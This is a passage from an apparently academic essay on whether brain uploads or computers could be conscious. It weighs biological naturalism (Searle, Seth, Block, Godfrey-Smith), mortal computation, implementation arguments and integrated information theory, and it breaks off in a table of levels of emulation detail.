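Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines. He says that an artificial brain with the same causal powers would also have a mind, and that its chemistry might be different. He leaves it to science to discover what those powers are.

Chalmers points out that nobody can explain how neurons produce experience either. Searle replies to people who doubt that science ever will, "We know it happens." That is a good reason to believe that brains can produce experience, but no reason to believe that computers can't.

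Searle does describe how researchers might find the mechanism. They would look for brain events that accompany consciousness, then test whether those events cause it by removing them in a conscious subject and inducing them in an unconscious one. A theory could come later. Searle compares this with Ignaz Semmelweis's work. Before anyone had a germ theory of disease, Semmelweis greatly reduced deaths from puerperal fever by making doctors wash their hands.

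Searle adds that such tests presuppose a living subject whose brain is at a suitable temperature and level of activity. If every subject has a living brain, the tests can show which events in it affect consciousness, but not whether the brain has to be alive, which is an important question for uploading.

### Seth on metabolism and self-maintenance

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are.

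Half of Seth's case is against the idea that a mind is like software. Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different machines, but Seth finds no such division between software and hardware in the brain. For example, some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so a spike can both send a signal and help maintain the cell. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a messenger, passes through cell membranes. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that a silicon replacement for a neuron would have to detect it at an impractical number of places.

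These examples suggest that a silicon neuron would be very hard to build. They do not show that experience depends on a neuron's housekeeping, and Seth has a separate argument for that:

1. The brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when they turn out wrong. What we perceive is the brain's current best guess.
2. Some of these guesses concern the inside of the body, and their main purpose is control. A predicted blood pressure, for instance, can act as a target. Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad, whereas visual experience presents objects in space.
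3. The work of staying alive goes all the way down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars and not itself.
4. The free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how organisms persist, may describe both perception and self-production.

The quantity in the fourth step is variational free energy, *F*. An organism can in principle estimate it from its sensory signals, *s*, and a model of their causes, and

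*F* ≥ −ln *p*(*s*),

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of the signals according to the model. Keeping *F* low therefore keeps the organism out of states that are very improbable for a creature of its kind, such as being dead. Under some standard assumptions, it also amounts to reducing errors in prediction. Metabolism involves free energy in the older, thermodynamic sense. Seth suggests that the two kinds of minimization are in some sense physically the same process, although he acknowledges that researchers dispute this.

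A functionalist could accept the first two steps, because an emulation could predict and regulate the heartbeat of a simulated body. Seth's case against uploads depends on the other two. According to *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an account of an interview with Seth, a complete simulation of a brain would also have to simulate its metabolism. But a simulated cell would not rebuild any part of the computer, and the computer would keep running if the cell died. On Seth's view, the upload would lack real self-maintenance.

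There is little direct evidence that consciousness depends on self-maintenance. Seth cites the biochemist Nick Lane, who suggests that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane is a primitive form of feeling, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Even if Lane is right about anaesthetics, they might remove consciousness by depriving neurons of the energy they need for signalling, just as a computer stops calculating when it loses power.

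Seth also remarks that, since all known conscious systems are alive, his view is no more speculative than the view that computation is enough. But a property found in every known conscious creature may still be incidental to consciousness. Animals share many features by descent, including DNA, which few people would say experience requires. Seth does have a reason for singling out self-maintenance, since it would help explain why so much of experience concerns the state of our bodies. This is the right kind of reason, but it is more convincing for experiences such as hunger and fear than for hearing a violin.

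In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and considers it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

On the version of his view that Seth favours, a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though he does not insist that it be carbon-based. He says that a robot that had to manage its own energy and keep itself intact would have a real form of self-regulation, but not self-production. He also admits that his case may be "wrong altogether".

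### Block on roles and the mechanisms that fill them

In a 2025 article, Ned Block asks whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. He first distinguishes a role from whatever fills it. Glass and cast iron are both fragile, because both break when struck, but glass breaks because its molecules are arranged irregularly and iron breaks because it contains tiny cracks. Functionalists identify consciousness with a role, like fragility, and Block asks why it could not instead be what fills the role, like the cracks.

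Block calls the mechanisms that fill computational roles "subcomputational". *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a functionalist's discussion of his article, explains that Block expects the objection that these mechanisms may themselves be smaller computations. He answers that if we keep breaking them down, we eventually reach something that is not a computation, unless the physical world is ultimately made of information. This answer is reasonable, but it applies equally to a silicon chip, so Block still has to say which mechanism matters and why.

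His main candidate is the way neurons alternate between electrical and chemical signaling. A signal travels along a neuron as an electrical pulse. At most synapses, the pulse triggers the release of a chemical, which then produces an electrical change in the next cell. A program that simulates a synapse calculates the results of this process without releasing any chemical.

Comb jellies, which probably belong to the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree, have an almost entirely electrical nervous system. All the animals that seem likely to be conscious, from insects to mammals, have nervous systems that use both electrical and chemical signals. Block takes this evolutionary evidence as a hint that the combination makes consciousness possible.

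Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, suggests that almost any advanced nervous system would need both electrical and chemical signalling. A brain that worked only by releasing chemicals into its surroundings would be slow, while a purely electrical one would be fast but might be bad at learning, because animals learn largely by modifying chemical synapses. So conscious animals might have electrochemical brains simply because they are good at learning, and the chemistry might contribute nothing further to experience.

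Block considers this sort of possibility himself. He discusses the role of chemistry in inhibition, by which one neuron makes another less likely to fire, but, as *Does consciousness require biology?* reports, he admits that some electrical synapses also inhibit. Godfrey-Smith also complains that Block has not explained why switching between electricity and chemistry should feel like anything. Functionalists face the same complaint, but Block needs an answer more than they do if he wants to show that this mechanism is special.

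Block's proposal allows for artificial minds. He concedes that the particular ions in our brains are not essential, so an engineer might build a conscious device out of artificial electrochemical parts. An ordinary computer would not be conscious under his proposal.

The choice between roles and mechanisms also changes which beings look like good candidates for consciousness. An accurate upload is an excellent candidate if roles matter, while a simple animal may be a poor one. If electrochemical mechanisms matter, the animal is a better candidate than the upload, even if the upload can talk at length about its inner life.

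### Godfrey-Smith on electrical rhythms

In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, Godfrey-Smith claims that a system's materials affect what it does, and that some of these differences matter to experience. He rejects the idea, which biological naturalists do not have to accept, that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in consciousness merely because of their materials.

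Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, objects to Chalmers's replacement argument. He denies that different hardware could perfectly duplicate how a brain functions, and says it could only approximate it more or less closely. A chip might respond a millisecond later than a neuron, or two signals that used to coincide might arrive at slightly different times. As surgeons replaced more neurons, the person's behaviour would change in small ways, and their experience might change too.

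Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy, so a chip only has to stay within the neuron's own range of variation. Godfrey-Smith thinks this overlooks how neurons change with their own activity, which lets small departures compound over time. But the brain's own noise presumably compounds too, without making people less conscious. The objection shows that a copy would drift away from the original, but it gives no particular reason to expect the copy's experience to fade.

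Godfrey-Smith's positive proposal might supply one. He thinks experience depends on a combination of two kinds of activity in nervous systems. One is signalling between neurons across synapses. The other is large-scale electrical rhythms, which an electroencephalogram (EEG) can detect through the scalp. These rhythms arise largely from ions crossing cell membranes in flows too weak to set off a spike. The rhythms make neurons more or less ready to fire, and the spikes in turn affect the rhythms. A neuron may take part in the activity of one group of cells or another, depending on exactly when it fires.

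Much of his evidence comes from Bruno van Swinderen's experiments on fruit flies. In one, researchers moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second in its brain. The rhythm responded to the object's shape and changed when the researchers introduced a reward. It became much weaker when the fly was in a sleep-like state. A slower wave recorded at the same time did not change with reward or sleep.

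In a later experiment, flies saw a large object and a small one flickering at different rates. Flies usually prefer large objects, and their brain activity mostly matched the large object's flicker. The researchers then trained the flies to associate the small object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in their brains. After this, the flies attended more to the small object, and their faster brain rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

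The experiments link the rhythms to attention, but flies cannot report whether they experience anything. Godfrey-Smith cites further research connecting such rhythms with sleep and anaesthesia in humans and other animals. He also sees a resemblance between the rhythms and experience itself. At any moment, a person's experience combines things in the foreground, things in the background, bodily feelings and a mood into a whole. A brain-wide pattern that all the senses can disturb would help to explain this structure.

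This link is more promising than any Block offers for synaptic chemistry, though it explains the structure of experience better than its existence. Block objects that modern lighting constantly exposes us to flicker that might disturb the brain's rhythms. If the rhythms matter so much, he asks, why doesn't the flicker have obvious effects on experience? Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but doesn't answer it.

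Godfrey-Smith argues that a computer simulating the brain's electrical rhythms would contain only a representation of them, even if it stored the strength of the electrical activity at each point in the brain and updated the numbers very quickly. He thinks consciousness requires the real process, or a physical copy of it with the right relations between its parts.

Such a copy would not need to be alive or made of the same materials as a brain. Godfrey-Smith thinks people may well be able to build one, with networks of connections and diffuse patterns of activity across the whole system. He concludes that today's "AI systems need new hardware."

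### Computation that depends on its medium

Other theorists accept that the brain computes but deny that anyone can separate the computation from the brain. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call their version biological computationalism. As Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* explains, it attributes two special features to the brain:

- Its processes at different scales, from molecules to whole networks, depend on one another so closely that no single level contains the algorithm. Milinkovic and Aru think this organization saves energy.
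- It combines discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in the fluids inside and around its cells.

Digital computers have neither feature in the relevant form. They work in discrete steps, and their designers separate software from hardware. Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation* says that on this view engineers may need to build new kinds of physical systems to create minds like ours. The theory therefore counts against uploads that run on ordinary computers, but not against every artificial mind.

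Researchers can partly test the claim about scales. Seth describes ways to measure whether knowing a system's small parts in detail improves predictions of its large-scale behaviour. In a working computer it does not, because a programmer can predict what the software will do without following individual electrons. If it does in the brain, an emulation that ignored the small parts would not accurately reproduce the brain's behaviour. The test would show how much detail to include, but not whether a program that included it would feel anything.

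A digital computer can only approximate the brain's continuous processes, but a functionalist can answer that Sandberg and Bostrom's softer test for emulation allows small errors. Milinkovic and Aru need evidence that continuity itself matters to experience, but so far their case is mainly about how brains process information.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the related idea of mortal computation in 2022. A mortal computation depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and ends when that hardware fails, whereas ordinary software is "immortal" because it can outlast any machine that runs it. Seth gives the example of Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on their components' position relative to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room.

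Seth uses the idea of mortal computation, which cannot be separated from the hardware that runs it, to argue against conscious software. Computers spend energy correcting errors to keep their 1s and 0s intact. Brains are so efficient that they probably have no energy to spare for this, which suggests that any computations they perform are mortal. This is a good reason to doubt that the brain contains a separate program that could be copied. But an ordinary computer might still reproduce the brain's activity by using much more energy, and people who wanted to be uploaded might accept that.

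Seth reports an argument by Kleiner that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal computation, so ordinary AI cannot be conscious. But on some versions of functionalism, a good enough simulation of a mortal computation would also be conscious, and it could run on an ordinary computer. One way to resolve this conflict is to say that the simulation performs a different computation from the one it simulates, even if the results are the same.

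Wang (2026) applies the idea to uploads in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* and finds three similarities between mortal computation and consciousness. Mortal computation needs a constant flow of energy, and the brain's energy use falls markedly in deep anaesthesia and coma. Mortal computation also depends on the structure and history of one particular system, much as an experience always belongs to one particular subject. Finally, it decays with its hardware, as consciousness does in degenerative disease.

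Wang concludes that uploading faces a dilemma. If the upload is not conscious, its survival is worthless to the person who made it. If it is conscious, its consciousness depends on its own hardware and history, so that consciousness belongs to the upload and not to the person.

The similarities are too loose to establish that consciousness is a mortal computation. Data centres also need energy, and their machines wear out. A functionalist would also expect consciousness to decline when disease breaks down the brain's organization. The second half of the dilemma concerns identity, and it allows for the possibility at issue here, that an artificial system could have experiences.

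### Which machines the theories exclude

Apart from the idea that consciousness simply arrives as machines get more intelligent, Seth distinguishes four possibilities, with different consequences for uploads:

| What consciousness depends on | An emulation on an ordinary computer | What kind of machine could be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Computations that ordinary computers can perform | Conscious if it performs the right ones | An ordinary computer |
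| Computations that only certain materials can perform | Uncertain, because it could only approximate them | One with suitable brain-like hardware |
| Physical activity that is not computation, such as continuous fields or exact timing | No reason to assume it is conscious | One with the same kind of activity |
| Living material itself | Not conscious | One that is alive |

Milinkovic and Aru belong in the second row, Godfrey-Smith belongs roughly in the third, and Seth leans towards the fourth. None of them rules out consciousness in every possible machine, though Descartes's dualism might.

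The difference matters for the ways of uploading that Chalmers describes. If Godfrey-Smith is right, scanning a brain and running the result in a data centre would not produce experience, but a patient might remain conscious if surgeons replaced their neurons with devices that sustained the same electrical rhythms. The patient would not be a file that anyone could back up or run on another computer.

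Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes a version of biological naturalism on which ordinary computers will never match the general abilities of a conscious animal, because those abilities require something biological. Schwitzgebel finds this speculative. If frogs are conscious, it implies that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's general abilities, and the progress of computers so far suggests otherwise.

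On the other version, a computer could have all the abilities of a conscious creature and still feel nothing. Schwitzgebel objects that this separates consciousness from everything it seems to do for us, such as helping us to learn, plan and cooperate. He tentatively places Godfrey-Smith with the first version and Searle with the second, with Block exploring both. But Godfrey-Smith fits the second better, because he suggests that a nervous system may make only a fine-grained difference to intelligence and a large one to experience. He can therefore allow for a very capable computer that feels nothing.

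Schwitzgebel also argues that intelligent life has probably evolved elsewhere from different materials, and that it would be a strange coincidence if only creatures with our chemistry were conscious. This is a problem for theories that tie experience to the particular chemistry of our synapses. It is much less of a problem for Seth's view, because these aliens would presumably be alive.

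## Whether a running program has the causal structure of the brain it simulates

Opponents of uploading point out that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Chalmers replies that a simulated computer is a computer. Both remarks are true, but the two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness, which a simulation doesn't produce, or more like computation, which it does.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, explain why neither comparison can settle the question. They start from the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system does, the algorithm it uses, and the physical process that carries out the algorithm. People can sort a list of names with several algorithms, and can run any of them on a laptop or with a box of index cards. A simulation keeps the algorithm but not the original material. A simulated storm is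 therefore not a storm, since a storm is a mass of moving air and water, but a calculator that exists only as software really does add. Comparing a simulated brain to a simulated storm thus assumes that consciousness depends on the material, while comparing it to a simulated calculator assumes that it doesn't.

Even if consciousness depends on organization, a computer running a brain simulation would produce consciousness only if it had the brain's organization, not just a description of it. Some philosophers worry that this condition is so easy to meet that a wall could meet it, while others think no ordinary computer could.

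### Can a wall run a program?

Putnam's work in the 1960s made functionalism popular, but he later turned against it. In 1988 he argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states. Suppose one such machine goes through the states A, B, A, B. Over four seconds a rock's atoms move about, so the rock passes through four slightly different physical states. If we count the first and third as A and the second and fourth as B, the rock has gone through the same sequence. With enough labels, the same method would work for a program that simulates a brain, so if running the right program were enough for consciousness, rocks would be conscious.

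Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program. He concluded that computation exists only relative to somebody who interprets an object as computing, and is not a physical feature of the object. If he is right, computation cannot be what makes an upload conscious, because whether someone is in pain does not depend on how an onlooker describes them.

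Chalmers answered in the 1990s that the rock matches the machine only on the one run that happened. To implement a computation, a system must also be able to go through the right states from a different starting state or with different input, and nothing about the rock guarantees this. Chalmers found that this condition was still too weak for simple machines without inputs, because a rock with a clock and a dial would satisfy it. He therefore also required the system's parts to match those of the computation. A brain's state combines the states of billions of neurons, and each neuron's next state depends on particular others. An implementation needs a distinct physical part for each neuron, with the same pattern of dependence among the parts, and a wall is very unlikely to have such parts.

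This also answers much of Searle's argument. An observer can choose which computation to ask about, but whether an object's parts affect one another in the required way does not depend on the observer. Similarly, a mountain's height does not depend on whether people measure it in feet or metres.

The idea that computation depends on an interpreter has returned in the debate about conscious AI. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) try to answer whatever is still persuasive about it. They accept that simulation is relative to an observer, because a number in a computer's memory represents a neuron's voltage only if somebody reads it that way. Implementation is more demanding, because the physical states must follow the computation's rules across a range of inputs and disturbances. But an observer might still produce a match by grouping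 the physical states artificially. Kanai and Ma therefore also require what they call intrinsic realization, meaning that the groupings must be real causal divisions in the system that affect how it responds to disturbances.

### Recordings, tables and loops

Kanai and Ma illustrate their condition with a small circuit. It has two memory cells, *x* and *y*, an input *u*, and an output that is always equal to *x*. At each step,

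*x*(*t*+1) = *y*(*t*) and *y*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) ⊕ *u*(*t*),

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and otherwise 0. Suppose both cells start at 0 and a single 1 arrives as input. The 1 enters *y*, moves to *x*, returns to *y*, and keeps circulating, so the output goes on alternating between 0 and 1 although nothing further arrives.

Several devices could produce the same output:

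| Device | When its output is right | What corresponds to *x* and *y* |
|---|---|---|
| A recording of one run | For one series of inputs | Nothing |
| A lookup table | For every series of inputs | Nothing, unless an interpreter supplies it |
| An "unfolded" circuit with new parts for each step | For every series up to a fixed length | A different pair of parts at each step |
| A circuit with two reusable memory cells | For every series of inputs | Two lasting parts |

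A theory that considers only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the reusable circuit, the unfolded circuit and the table over the number of steps that the unfolded circuit covers. Kanai and Ma can, because they also consider what would happen if someone intervened on the internal parts. Holding *y* at 0 takes one intervention on the reusable circuit. In the unfolded circuit, it takes a separate intervention at each step on the part that plays *y*'s role. The table has no part that plays that role.

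Excluding the recording and the table is reasonable, since neither contains anything like the process it imitates. The unfolded circuit is harder to exclude, because its parts influence one another just as the values of *x* and *y* do, and it is hard to see why experience should require the same two parts to be used every time. Kanai and Ma leave open whether lasting parts matter to consciousness.

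Kanai and Ma's main theorem is that if consciousness depends only on this intrinsic organization, a machine that realizes the organization of a conscious brain has the same experience as that brain. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The theorem is useful mainly because it requires critics to name something that a program lacks, rather than just remark that it is only a simulation. Kanai and Ma do not claim that ordinary computers realize the brain's organization. A computer may move a simulated neuron's data around its memory, so whether the neuron counts as a lasting part depends on how coarsely one describes the machine. They acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing the right level of description.

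Every account that appeals to what a system would have done faces a further difficulty. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin described a machine, Olympia, that mechanically runs through one fixed sequence of states. It has standby equipment that would take over if the input were different. The machine satisfies the conditions for running a certain program only while the equipment is attached. But the equipment does nothing during the run, so it seems absurd that disconnecting it could end an experience.

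Kanai and Ma reply that equipment that stays idle throughout a run is not part of the machine's organization, whereas the cell *y* is in use at every step. This reply deals with the Olympia case but raises a problem for brains, where many neurons that could have fired stay silent during a given experience. According to another theory, those silent neurons contribute to the experience, and an ordinary computer could not have a brain's causal structure.

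### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT), which starts from experience and works back to the physical systems that could support it. As Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, explain, the theory takes five features to be true of every experience. It exists for its own subject, it is this experience and no other, it is a single whole, it has definite limits, and it has a structure. Tononi and his collaborators then look for physical systems with matching features, which they define by cause and effect. In outline, the calculation goes as follows:

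1. Describe the system as a set of units, each of which is on or off, and write down how likely each state of the whole set is to lead to every other state.
2. For any group of units, measure how far its present state constrains the group's own past and future. Then find the way of cutting the group into parts that reduces this the least. The amount lost at that cut is φₛ ("small phi"). If it is zero, the group is only a collection of parts.
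3. Find the group with the highest φₛ. This group is called a complex, and nothing that overlaps with it can be conscious.
4. List the causes and effects that subsets of units have within the complex, and the ways in which these overlap. The sum of their strengths is Φ ("big phi"), the quantity of consciousness. Their pattern determines what the experience is like.

Φ is measured in "ibits", and its value depends heavily on how a network is wired. Chandaria and colleagues reproduce two networks of six units each. The one in which signals mostly flow in a single direction has a Φ of 0.48 ibits, while the one with many varied loops has a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

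According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain whose causal structure closely resembled that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are. But *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) says that the units of such a structure must be physical, so real neurons probably qualify and the "virtual" neurons in a program do not. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015), Tononi and Koch draw an analogy with a simulated giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer.

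Chalmers has pointed out, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* repeats, that the networks IIT analyses are textbook examples of computational systems. An ordinary computer can therefore implement any of them. According to IIT, this is not enough to reproduce the network's consciousness, because only the causal structure of the computer's own circuits counts.

### Four units and a computer

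*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a very small stored-program computer simulates a system of four units, P, Q, R and S, that affect one another directly. Four of the computer's units hold the current states of P, Q, R and S, while others store the rules for getting from one state to the next. A component called a multiplexer uses the current state to look up the next one, and a clock controls when the computer replaces the old state with the new one.

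| | Four-unit system | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates needed for one step | 1 | 8 |
| φₛ of the whole | Above 0 | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ of each complex | 391.25 ibits | 6 ibits or less |

Chandaria and colleagues summarize the result by giving the computer a Φ of less than 6. According to the theory, the computer as a whole has no experience and there are only 24 separate fragments, so this figure should not be read as the measure of one faint experience. The theory does not allow the fragments' values to be added together, but even if it did, the total could not exceed 144.

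Findlay and colleagues then changed the target to a four-unit system that follows Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. The new target had a very different causal structure, but the computer's stayed simple and changed little. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, such as the clock and the multiplexer, through which influences between the simulated units must pass. They argue that a larger computer of this design would break up in the same way, so one that simulated a whole brain would not have the brain's experience.

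Chandaria and colleagues point out that the two systems use different algorithms and match only in their inputs and outputs. A computational functionalist who cares about the algorithm can therefore agree that they differ in experience. This is correct, but the computer does more than imitate outputs. If someone changed the stored state of P between steps, the next states of all four simulated units would match those in the original after the same change. The computer has much of the target's organization when described coarsely, in periods of eight updates. Chalmers accepts that a clerk with enough paper could keep a mind going, so he would presumably say that the computer has whatever experience the four units have.

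In the original, P acts on the other units directly. In the computer, it acts on them through a stored table that someone could replace. Functionalists think it matters only that the other units depend on P, while IIT's supporters think it also matters how P affects them. The Φ values cannot settle this disagreement, because Φ measures consciousness only if IIT is true.

Supporters of IIT have considered the coarser description. The theory allows large units made of many small ones, but only if each large unit is itself integrated. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still fails at larger scales, because the parts that meet this condition do not correspond to P, Q, R and S. Kanai and Ma object that a computer's natural units might be combinations of quantities spread across many pieces of hardware, rather than the pieces themselves. They also question the rule, used in the third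 step of the calculation, that overlapping systems cannot both be conscious. Without that rule, a simulation might be conscious at its own scale regardless of what was happening at the scale of its circuits.

IIT's supporters derive that rule from the definite limits of experience. However, definite limits on one person's experience do not rule out a second subject that shares some of the same neurons. The derivation depends on ruling out such a subject, and introspection cannot do this because nobody could tell by introspecting whether one was there.

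*Only what exists can cause* (2022) draws an even stronger conclusion from the four-unit example, that the computer exists as a single thing only for the people who find it useful and is otherwise an aggregate of "dust". This resembles Searle's claim that computation depends on an interpreter, but adds a supporting calculation. But the same reasoning implies that rocks, cars and human bodies don't exist as single things in their own right either, which many readers will find harder to accept than a conscious computer.

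### Evidence from human brains

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that more sophisticated machines will not resolve this dispute, and that we should judge each theory by how well it explains consciousness in people. IIT has had some success here. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but seems unnecessary for experience, which IIT explains by noting that the cerebellum is divided into many modules that barely interact. During some seizures, neurons across the brain fire together and the patient loses consciousness. IIT explains this as the brain having too few different states available.

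The same idea led to a clinical test in which doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure the complexity of the electrical response. Marshall and colleagues describe the resulting score, the perturbational complexity index, as the most accurate clinical marker of consciousness. It works during anaesthesia and sleep, and in patients with brain injuries. The index does not measure Φ, but the test supports the claim that activity in a conscious brain is both integrated and varied. A functionalist can accept that claim too, since the brain's computations might require the same features.

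The Cogitate Consortium published a more direct test in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory (the view that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely) agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. Other researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. As IIT predicted, activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did. But the researchers did not find the sustained synchronization among areas there that IIT also predicted. The burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared was also mostly missing. IIT's failed prediction is important for uploading because it was about connections between brain areas, and IIT also relies on connections when it excludes computers. The failure does not refute IIT, whose supporters can question whether the recordings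 would have revealed the synchronization.

Some critics doubt that experiments could ever confirm IIT. Their "unfolding argument" uses circuits like the one in Kanai and Ma's example. In principle, one can replace any network that has loops with a longer one that has none and gives the same outputs over a fixed period. The replacement would have little or no integrated information, but it would give the same reports about experience. We therefore could not tell from such reports whether loops matter.

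*On the utility of toy models* defends the theory against a substitution argument of this kind. It argues that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, but that nothing comparable validates the reports of the system that replaces them. The reply is fair if one already accepts that the replacement may feel nothing, but it also means giving up the principle behind Chalmers's argument against fading experience, that a rational system which sincerely describes its experience is generally right.

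### Would neuromorphic hardware make a difference?

Neuromorphic computers have circuits that imitate the layout of a nervous system, with many simple parts working at once. According to *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of integrated information theory (IIT), Tononi and Koch claim that such a computer would be conscious if its connections and dynamics were similar to the brain's. They claim that an emulation on a conventional computer would not be conscious, even if it was equivalent to a human being.

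Marshall and colleagues say, more cautiously, that neuromorphic and quantum machines might support high values of Φ. They propose to find out by programming a model of a neuromorphic computer to simulate a small target system. The calculation will be hard. Findlay and colleagues could analyse their system of 117 on-off units, which has 2¹¹⁷ (about 1.7 × 10³⁵) possible states, only because its bottlenecks allowed shortcuts. A neuromorphic machine has no such bottlenecks, which makes it a better candidate for consciousness but also harder to analyse.

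Marshall and colleagues also want to add randomness to both systems, because they now think a system needs some indeterminism to have real alternatives. Chandaria and colleagues describe the original four units as deterministic, so the figure of 391.25 may also need revising.

A chip described as "neuromorphic" does not necessarily have the causal structure of a brain. Some of these chips use one digital circuit to update many simulated neurons in turn, which creates the same kind of shared pathway that divided the small computer into separate systems. If IIT is right, the conclusion changes only when separate physical parts affect one another the way neurons do.

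If IIT is right, a patient's survival could depend on the method of gradual uploading. In Chalmers's account, surgeons could either replace the neurons with silicon circuits in the brain or run the replacements on a computer that communicates with the brain by radio. He holds that the choice makes no difference to experience. On IIT, a patient with the circuits in place might remain conscious, while a patient whose neurons had all become programs on a conventional computer would not, even though both would behave in exactly the same way.

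### A simulated physical duplicate

Brown argued that zombies are possible, using the case of a perfect simulation of a person inside a perfect simulation of our physics. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature physically identical to a conscious person but without any experience. Materialists usually deny that zombies are possible because they think the physical facts settle the facts about experience. Brown thought a materialist who takes consciousness to be biological can accept that they are possible, because the simulated person would be a zombie.

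Chalmers denies that the simulated person is a physical duplicate. The simulated brain would look to other people in the simulation just as our brains look to us, but he compares this to Twin Earth, an imaginary planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, and so is not water even if the inhabitants call it "water".

Chalmers's reply is convincing. Brown can count the simulated person as a physical duplicate only by treating simulated matter as matter, which a biological naturalist has no reason to do. It is like counting the rain in the simulated storm as wet.

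Chalmers adds that if consciousness depends on what carries out the basic physical functions, the biological view begins to look like a kind of Russellian monism. Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, holds that physics describes only what matter does, and that consciousness depends on what matter is in itself. Godfrey-Smith and Seth don't have to accept this, because the differences they point to between a brain and a computer, in electrical activity and metabolism, are ordinary physical ones. Scientists can observe them without knowing what matter is in itself.

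### If matter itself has experience

Panpsychists hold that experience, or something from which experience is built, is a basic property of matter, like mass or charge. A related view, panqualityism, holds that qualities such as redness exist throughout the physical world, even when nobody experiences them. Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, argue that if either view is true, digital simulations of people may have no experience, or only incoherent experience.

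Summers and Arvan begin with the difference between analogue and digital devices. In an old-fashioned thermometer, mercury expands as the temperature rises. A digital computer can represent the expansion in 1s and 0s, but nothing in the computer expands. They cite evidence that brains are more like the mercury thermometer. The size of a neuron's spike can matter as well as its presence, and neurons can influence others at a distance through electric fields. Experienced qualities also seem to vary continuously, as when an orange gets gradually brighter. If matter has such qualities, a brain might produce experience by combining and varying them directly, while a computer would only store numbers that represent them.

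An analogue computer might do better, but Summers and Arvan doubt it. Existing analogue computers manipulate only a few quantities, such as voltage and frequency, whereas the particles in a brain also have mass, spin and other properties that might contribute to experience. The only analogue simulator able to reproduce our experience might be a brain. They conclude that we could live in a simulation only as brains connected to one, which is what Dainton calls a hard simulation.

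Summers and Arvan do not commit themselves to panpsychism, and panpsychism alone would not be enough for their argument to succeed. If the electrons in a neuron have some trace of experience, so do the electrons in a chip, and the voltages that represent 1 and 0 are also continuous quantities. The panpsychist needs a rule for when these traces combine into a single subject. If they combine wherever there is the right organization, uploads will be conscious, and Summers and Arvan themselves cite Chalmers as a defender of such views about matter. If the rule is more like IIT's, an upload on a conventional computer will consist of many separate traces of experience that never form a single subject.

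Experience could also seem smooth without having a continuous basis. A digital photograph with enough shades of orange looks perfectly smooth because people cannot distinguish neighbouring shades. Summers and Arvan admit that nobody knows how far the brain uses properties such as mass and spin to produce experience. Their argument gives a panpsychist a reason to be unsure about uploads, but not yet a reason to think that brains can use the experience in matter in a way that computers cannot.

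## How much detail must be copied, and what brain simulations have shown

People who agree that a good enough copy of a brain would be conscious can still disagree about what the copy has to contain. If an emulation leaves out something that affects how the brain works, it is not a functional isomorph of that brain, and Chalmers's argument does not apply to it. Steinhart would include the rest of the body, but choosing the level of detail is hard even for the brain alone. A model might describe anything from the signals between brain regions to the position of every molecule.

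### From brain regions to molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail:

| Level | What the model describes |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Mental functions, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions and the connections between them |
| 3. Populations | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and the changing state of its synapses |
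| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each neuron |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
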